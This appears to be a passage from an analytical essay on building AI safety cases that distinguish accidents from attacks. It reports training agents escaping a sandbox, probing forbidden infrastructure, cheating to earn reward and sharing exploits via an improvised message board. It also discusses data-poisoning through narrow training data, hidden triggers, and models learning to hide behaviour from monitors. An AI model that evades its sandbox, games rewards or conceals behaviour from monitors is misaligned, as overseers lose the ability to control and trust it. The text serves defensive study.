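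This case supports Yudkowsky's argument. No hostile person chose Hugging Face as a target, and passing a test is an innocent goal, but the agents still found routes that OpenAI's engineers had not accounted for. Having many agents also made an escape more likely. In an invented example, 20,000 agents each have a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of the sandbox. About 20 will find one, and if they can post it on a shared board, all the others can use it. OpenAI found afterwards that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make its models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during these tests. In this example, cutting each agent's chance a hundredfold would still leave about an 18 per cent chance that at least one got out.

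But the incident also fits the view that training does not reason strategically against a defender. OpenAI traces the behaviour to ordinary faults in training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without access to the original. It found a way to copy the original and received the reward, so the training algorithm reinforced cheating. Attempts to probe forbidden infrastructure became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the model. This was not goal misgeneralisation as Shah and colleagues define it, because their definition requires correct feedback and the feedback here was wrong.

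The message board may be closer to their definition. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool and believes they generalised this to improvised channels, although training then rewarded some of that behaviour as well. The algorithm rewarded what scored well, and the agents it produced then looked for ways past OpenAI's controls. This account doesn't require a training process that works against its designers' aims. METR did not investigate the training, so the explanation rests on OpenAI's own review.

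One incident cannot show how often training produces such agents. OpenAI calls it an outlier that required impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time and messages from other agents. That may be right, but some of these conditions are hard to avoid. OpenAI says it is difficult, when training at such a large scale, to ensure that every problem can be solved in the intended way. It also found that agents were more likely to use the board when their tasks were harder or they worked longer. Testers who gave their agents only solvable tasks and little time would probably have seen much less of this behaviour, and might have concluded that the sandbox was adequate.

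### Attackers who rely on generalisation

In the reverse case, there is a hostile person, but the finished system need not search for anything. In late 2025, Betley and other researchers described "weird generalisation", in which training a language model on a narrow and apparently harmless subject changes its behaviour on unrelated ones. One model trained on outdated names for birds answered other questions as though it were living in the nineteenth century. Another was trained on personal details that were each innocuous but together matched a notorious dictator, and it expressed views like his.

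An attacker could supply data of this kind, and the training algorithm would produce the harmful behaviour while working as its developers intended. A filter that examined the examples one at a time might find nothing wrong, because the harm would come from what the examples had in common. The same researchers showed that a model can infer a hidden trigger, and the behaviour that goes with it, when neither appears in the training data. Searching the data for suspicious triggers can therefore fail, because it relies on the attacker having put one there.

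This attack differs from an accident mainly in how the data was chosen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one harmless-looking dataset in 10,000 would make a model dangerous. A developer who used 20 such datasets in a year would have a 0.2 per cent chance of using a dangerous one by accident. An attacker who tested 10,000 of them on a similar model would have about a 63 per cent chance of finding a dangerous one, or about 95 per cent with 30,000, and could then offer it to the developer. Measuring how often ordinary datasets make models dangerous would not reveal this risk.

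Generalisation is hard to predict, so a dataset that corrupts the attacker's own model may have no effect on the developer's. Making a model behave badly in general is also probably easier than making it loyal to a particular person, so this kind of attack seems better suited to sabotage than to gaining control.

A model that someone has corrupted in this way may behave just like one that went wrong by accident. If a saboteur had added the tasks that rewarded OpenAI's agents for cheating, the agents could have done the same things. Investigators could not have detected the sabotage from the agents' behaviour and would have had to find out where the tasks came from.

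## What each source of failure requires of a safety argument

Investigators can look for signs of sabotage after a system has failed. But developers arguing beforehand that it is safe have no failure to examine, so they must address both accidents and attacks. They can learn a good deal about accidents from random tests. To address attacks, they need to have people try hard to break the system and to limit who can access it.

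### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Suppose developers try a system on 3,000 cases picked at random from ordinary use, and it never fails. If the trials are independent and the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean run is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰.

At a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, this comes to about 5 per cent, so the developers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent. The earlier limit of 0.3 per cent for 1,000 harmless cases came from the same calculation. In general, the limit after *n* clean trials is about 3 ÷ *n*, which is known as the rule of three.

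A system that people use a million times a day could fail 1,000 times a day and still stay within a limit of one failure per 1,000 uses. To show that it fails less than once in a million uses, the developers would need three million trials without a failure. The trials also need to be independent. If the 3,000 cases are 30 questions, each in 100 nearly identical wordings, they may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials, which would give a limit of about 10 per cent.

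The rule also assumes that conditions in use will resemble those in the tests. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, imagines a program that detects Covid-19 but mistakes SARS for it. Suppose the program gets every SARS patient wrong and everyone else right, and one patient in 10,000 at the test hospital has SARS (these numbers are invented). It then has a 74 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. At a hospital where one patient in 50 has SARS, it will be wrong 2 per cent of the time, which is 20 times the supposed limit.

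A larger random sample from the same source may not reveal such a problem, so developers also need to deliberately vary conditions in training and in tests. Vandenburgh describes a real Covid detector that relied partly on the space above patients' shoulders, which differed between the two collections of X-rays used to train it. Researchers tested it on images that combined healthy lungs with backgrounds from Covid patients, a change equivalent to moving the coin in CoinRun, and it did worse.

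The limit does not protect against someone who chooses the input, such as a person who submits a SARS patient's X-ray to get a false Covid diagnosis. To rule this out by random testing, developers would have to show that the failure rate is exactly zero, which no number of failure-free trials can do.

The limit does help in assessing one crude attack, which Gilmer and colleagues call the "test set attack". The attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs and hopes that the system will fail on one of them. At a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, this takes about 1,000 tries on average. That would discourage someone who had to visit a clinic each time, but not someone with a program that could submit 1,000 inputs a minute.

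### Forecasting rare behaviour

Developers often test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries, then release it to users who send billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to get more information from each test. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that the model refused once may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability.

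Their forecasts depend on how this probability grows for the riskiest query as the number of queries increases. If we write the probability as 10⁻ᵏ, a smaller *k* means a greater risk. The method assumes that *k* shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In an invented example, the riskiest query in 100 has a one in a million chance of producing a harmful answer (*k* = 6), and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance (*k* = 4). Each tenfold increase therefore cuts *k* by a third, so the riskiest query in 10,000 should have about a one in 464 chance, and the riskiest in 100,000 about one in 60.

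Jones and colleagues fitted this pattern to the ten riskiest queries in each test set. When they used 900 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information to forecast how risky the worst of 90,000 would be, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86 per cent of the time. Across all such tests, the method's forecast was too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method. The method is accurate enough to warn developers of trouble, but a factor of ten is a wide margin of error for a guarantee.

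Most of these tests measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of saying the same thing. A smaller test counted any answer that contained a key piece of information. In that test, the forecasts correctly predicted in 75 per cent of cases whether the riskiest query would produce such an answer more than half the time.

Small risks can also add up. If 500,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one will, although no single query looks dangerous.

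Jones and colleagues describe some of this work as forecasting misuse. They assume that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test, and that the people sending them do not adapt, though they accept that real adversaries may. The forecasts therefore apply to malicious users only if they keep making the same sorts of request.

Testers can instead search directly for the worst behaviour. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search may find failures too rare to occur in practice, and may miss others because testers searched in the wrong place. The rare failures matter little if the concern is accidents, but a great deal if an attacker could run the same search.

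Before release, developers may also want to see what rare failures look like. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods of generating realistic examples of a rare behaviour. No earlier training method beat the simple baseline of sampling from the model until some real examples appear, then training a copy of the model on them.

### Staged release

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) lists four remedies for AI mistakes: making systems more capable, keeping them out of situations with extreme stakes, using "shields" that check whether an action is safe, and releasing systems in stages. A staged release gives developers a sample of real use while the number of users is still small. The researchers think that ordinary safety engineering can greatly reduce mistakes because no adversary is involved.

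Suppose a system fails once in 20,000 uses. If the developers released it to everyone at once, a million uses would produce about 50 failures. If they instead allowed 10,000 uses and then 100,000 more, they would almost certainly see a failure before the second stage ended, but would expect only five or six in total. They could then stop and repair the system. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during a release, which might give developers a warning before any failure occurred.

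This works because accidents are not timed to happen in the final stage. An attacker who has found a flaw, however, may hold off using it until people trust the system with something valuable, and a planted loyalty could stay dormant until then. A first stage without incidents is therefore good evidence about accidents among similar users, but weak evidence about attacks.

### Red teams with a head start

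Developers can test a defence by trying to misuse the system themselves. Shah, Irpan and colleagues call it naive to conclude that outsiders would fail because the developers did, since a real attacker may put in much more effort. They would compensate by giving the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences or a weaker version of them to attack.

Weakening a defence during testing can make the test more informative. Suppose a monitor blocks any request with a danger score above 50 out of 100, and one attempt in 10,000 gets past it. A red team with time for 500 attempts has only about a 5 per cent chance of getting through, while attackers who can make 50,000 attempts have a 99 per cent chance. If the developers raise the blocking score to 80 for the test, and one attempt in 100 now gets through, the red team also has a 99 per cent chance. If the red team failed against this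 weaker monitor, that would be much better evidence that the real one was strong than if it had failed against the real one.

The numbers match only because each attempt was exactly 100 times as likely to succeed against the weaker monitor, and attackers had 100 times as many attempts. Real developers don't know either figure. A red team that beats the weaker monitor also hasn't proved that the real one would fail. Shah, Irpan and colleagues say that red teams can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this to overall risk needs more research.

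They also recommend separating the red team from the people who built the defence, or bringing in outsiders, because builders who test their own work may overlook what they missed while building it. The red team should attack the assumptions behind the safety argument as well as the defence. A team told to stay inside the threat boundary can test only whether the defence stops the threats it is meant to stop, so developers also have to let the team look for targets outside the boundary.

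An AI system that might search for gaps in its safeguards by itself needs similar testing, even if its goal arose by accident. Shah, Irpan and colleagues would treat such a system as an untrusted insider, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does.

### Access, secrecy and the last move

An attacker has to reach a system to exploit its flaws, so Shah, Irpan and colleagues want to reduce the number of people who can access a model's parameters on their own authority. Staff would do their ordinary work through a few interfaces, which the company could harden. Developers also have to protect what they have audited, because an audit means little if someone can swap the model afterwards or if the training data has no tamper-proof record.

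Developers need a list of the points where outsiders can touch the system to decide what to harden. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) surveys systems that predict the results of their own actions. It covers accidental failures and attacks at each of six stages that information passes through, from the original data to the feedback that updates the system. For instance, a robot may forget an obstacle that has gone out of sight, or someone may tamper with what it observes. A better memory might stop the robot from forgetting the obstacle, but tampering calls for protecting the sensors.

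Companies may also want to keep the details of their tests secret, mainly so that attackers can't try out many versions of a planted loyalty in private and submit one that passes.

Kerckhoffs's principle allows this kind of secrecy if the secret is easy to replace. Auditors can write new questions after a leak, but their general method is harder to replace because it may have taken years to develop, and employees will remember it when they move to another company. Secrecy also doesn't protect against an insider who already knows the details, and attackers who knew nothing about the MELON defence still beat it 76 per cent of the time. Outside researchers can't point out mistakes in tests they have never seen, so secrecy may also leave more accidental flaws undiscovered.

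A sensible compromise is to keep the details private but give them to the red team. The company can then claim only the protection that held up against an informed attacker, and treat anything secrecy adds as a bonus.

Someone who wants to plant a loyalty in training must finish before release, so auditors can act last, for example by drawing names after the developers have finished. They can also choose new tests, use more computing power than the attacker had, or retrain the model. They might plant several hidden triggers of their own and train the model to ignore them, hoping that this also disables the attacker's trigger, though how well that would work is an open question. Auditors lose the advantage of acting last once somebody can change the model again, and an attacker whose trigger survives can still choose when to use it.

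Researchers can measure how much defenders gain from secrecy and from acting last by running a contest between two teams. They keep the defenders' methods unchanged while the attackers practise against them, then keep the successful attack unchanged while the defenders look for a way to stop it. If the defenders can win only by keeping their methods secret or acting last, a company that relies on those methods will need the same advantage.

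### Dividing a budget

Planners who assign fixed probabilities to attacks ignore the fact that attackers can adapt to defences. The US government's first assessment of bioterrorism risk, completed in January 2006, had this problem. According to the National Academies, the assessment was meant partly to help the government rebalance its biodefence spending, so any error could have misdirected money.

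The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) criticised the department's assessment for mathematical and statistical mistakes, for models far more detailed than the data could support, and for representing terrorists' behaviour without treating them as intelligent adversaries. An intelligent adversary may respond to new spending by choosing a different attack, which changes the probabilities that justified the spending. The department replied that it would adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations, which left it room to reject some.

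Golany and colleagues (2009) found that the best way to divide a defence budget depends on whether the threat is chance or a strategic opponent. For example, a company might have $10 million to protect two depots. An incident at depot A would do $100 million of damage, and each $1 million spent there reduces this by $4 million. An incident at depot B would do $80 million of damage, and each $1 million spent there reduces this by $6 million. Accidents are equally likely at either depot, but an attacker would choose the one where the damage is greater.

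| Spending (invented figures) | Damage at A | Damage at B | Average damage from an accident | Damage from an attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $10 million on A | $60m | $80m | $70m | $80m |
| $10 million on B | $100m | $20m | $60m | $100m |
| $8 million on A, $2 million on B | $68m | $68m | $68m | $68m |

The company should spend everything on depot B if it is guarding against accidents, because each dollar prevents more damage there. If it is guarding against an attacker, it should divide the money so that neither depot is a better target. If it instead assumed that each depot had a 50 per cent chance of being attacked, it would protect only B, and the attacker would go to A.

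When both kinds of incident are possible, the better choice depends on how common attacks are. If attacks make up a share *q* of incidents, spending everything on B results in average damage of 60 + 40*q* million dollars, while dividing the budget results in 68 million for any *q*. Dividing the budget is therefore better if more than a fifth of incidents are attacks.

### Whether to plan for the worst case

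A cautious company might always plan for an attack to avoid estimating that share. For the two depots, this would add $8 million in damage per accident. Similarly, many machine learning defences increase the number of mistakes on ordinary inputs.

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained a classifier to respond similarly to a photograph and a slightly altered copy of it. Accuracy under attack was 27.9 per cent, compared with 0.7 per cent for ordinary training, while accuracy on unaltered photographs fell slightly, to 72 per cent. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a plot from this research showing that the defence is worth using only if attackers are present at least 7.1 per cent of the time and use the kind of attack tested.

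If a defence loses *a* percentage points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains *g* points under attack, it is worth using when attackers supply more than

*a* ÷ (*a* + *g*)

of the inputs. Here the gain was 27.2 points, so a threshold of 7.1 per cent implies a loss of about two points. As in the calculation by Raff and colleagues, costlier attacks strengthen the case for the defence: if each did ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the threshold would fall to about 0.8 per cent. A third classifier in the plot did better than the defended one on ordinary photographs and better than the undefended one under attack, but it was never the best choice at any share of attackers. A compromise between two defences can therefore be worse than picking whichever suits the circumstances.

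Ian Goodfellow, who worked on both papers, thinks that assuming an attacker is never present is unrealistically optimistic in most cases, and that assuming one is always present is unrealistically pessimistic. He would try to match the conditions in which people will use the system. This is reasonable, but attackers may become more common once an attack is worthwhile, and the measured gain may be wrong.

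The claimed gain was probably wrong here. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the released version of the defence more persistently, within the limits its designers had set, and accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent. The designers accepted this result but said their published figures came from different models, which they had not released. If those models were equally weak, the defence gave no benefit under attack, and would not have been justified however large the share of attackers. A calculation that weighs accidents against attacks still needs a strong red team to supply the figure for attacks.

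Vandenburgh objects to worst-case planning for a different reason. He argues that people can trust a model only if they are in a position to know its answers are right, which requires that those answers could not easily have been wrong. Human judgment meets no stricter standard. A zoo visitor can know that an animal is a zebra, even though someone could in principle have painted a mule to look like one. On this view, a model needs to withstand only the shifts its users can expect to encounter. If attacks are likely, users can secure the system against attackers instead of making the model resist every attack.

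This works well for a hospital scanner that only trained staff can use. Vandenburgh makes an exception when users can't secure the inputs and sophisticated attackers are likely, as with programs that detect fake social media accounts. But his test covers only whether an answer could easily be wrong, and a safety argument must also consider how much harm an error would do. Unlikely attacks on a zoo sign and a power grid may be equally far from anyone's experience, but only the attack on the grid would do enough harm to justify an expensive defence.

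Worst-case planning is easiest to justify when attackers can choose the input and a single successful attack could do lasting damage. In an application that sorts holiday photographs, two percentage points of accuracy on ordinary inputs may matter more than worst-case robustness.

### Remedies that make the other problem worse

If a defence against small alterations makes a model misclassify more ordinary pictures, it causes more accidents. Gilmer and colleagues point out that it also makes the test set attack easier.

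Remedies for accidents can also help attackers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, consider future AI systems that would outperform people at virtually every kind of intellectual work. Alignment research tries to make such systems do what their designers or users want, which should prevent them from pursuing goals of their own. But a would-be dictator also needs an obedient system, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

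They think some approaches to alignment could in principle avoid this trade-off, and they do not recommend leaving systems misaligned. They want developers to combine alignment with robustness, controls on what AI systems can do, and good governance. A safety argument that relies on obedience therefore also has to cover whose instructions the system will obey and what would stop that person from abusing it.

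Training can also make a monitor less useful. If a monitor catches a system misbehaving, developers may be tempted to train the system until the monitor stops flagging it. Shah, Irpan and colleagues warn that the system may learn to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it. Reported accidents would then fall, but the monitor would be less useful against a system working against its developers.

### Writing the safety case

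A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. Shah, Irpan and colleagues describe two types. An inability case is an argument that the system lacks the capability to cause the harm, so its defences hardly matter. A red-teamed case assumes that the system has the capability, and uses attempts to break its defences as evidence that they reduce the risk enough.

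An inability case can cover both accidents and attacks, because nobody can misuse a capability the system lacks. The case no longer holds if the system gains that capability, for example through further training or a new tool. A case based on red-teaming has to address accidents and attacks separately, since a company could have excellent evidence about one and almost none about the other.

The safety case for an AI agent that pays a company's invoices might first set a boundary within which the agent handles invoices of up to $10,000 from suppliers on an approved list. It might also assume that attackers may know how the agent works and can send it emails and invoices, but cannot alter the agent or the list. The company would then need separate evidence about accidents and about attacks.

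| | Accidents | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent gets fewer than 0.1 per cent of payments wrong | An outsider cannot make the agent pay an account that is not on the list |
| Evidence | It made no mistakes on 3,000 past invoices picked at random | A red team with full knowledge and weaker defences to beat could not do it |
| Main assumption | Future invoices will resemble past ones | Two employees must approve every change to the list, and they do not collude |
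| What would void the claim | Six wrong payments among 2,000 in a month, or many invoices of a new kind | One successful attack, or one unapproved change to the list |

If the accident claim is true, the company should expect at most two accidental mistakes in 2,000 payments. One or two mistakes would not be a good reason to withdraw the claim, but six or more would be, because that many would happen less than one time in 50 if the claim were true. A single successful attack is enough to refute the attack claim, and the attacker may be able to repeat it the next day.

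The company therefore has to investigate whether each wrong payment was an accident or an attack before counting it. If it counted a successful attack as an accident, a month with one bad payment in 2,000 would look excellent.

The main assumptions also need monitoring, because they may fail before any harm occurs. A safety case for OpenAI's sandbox might have assumed that agents could not communicate with one another. That assumption would have failed in May 2026, when agents left notes in the package store, about two months before the attack on Hugging Face.
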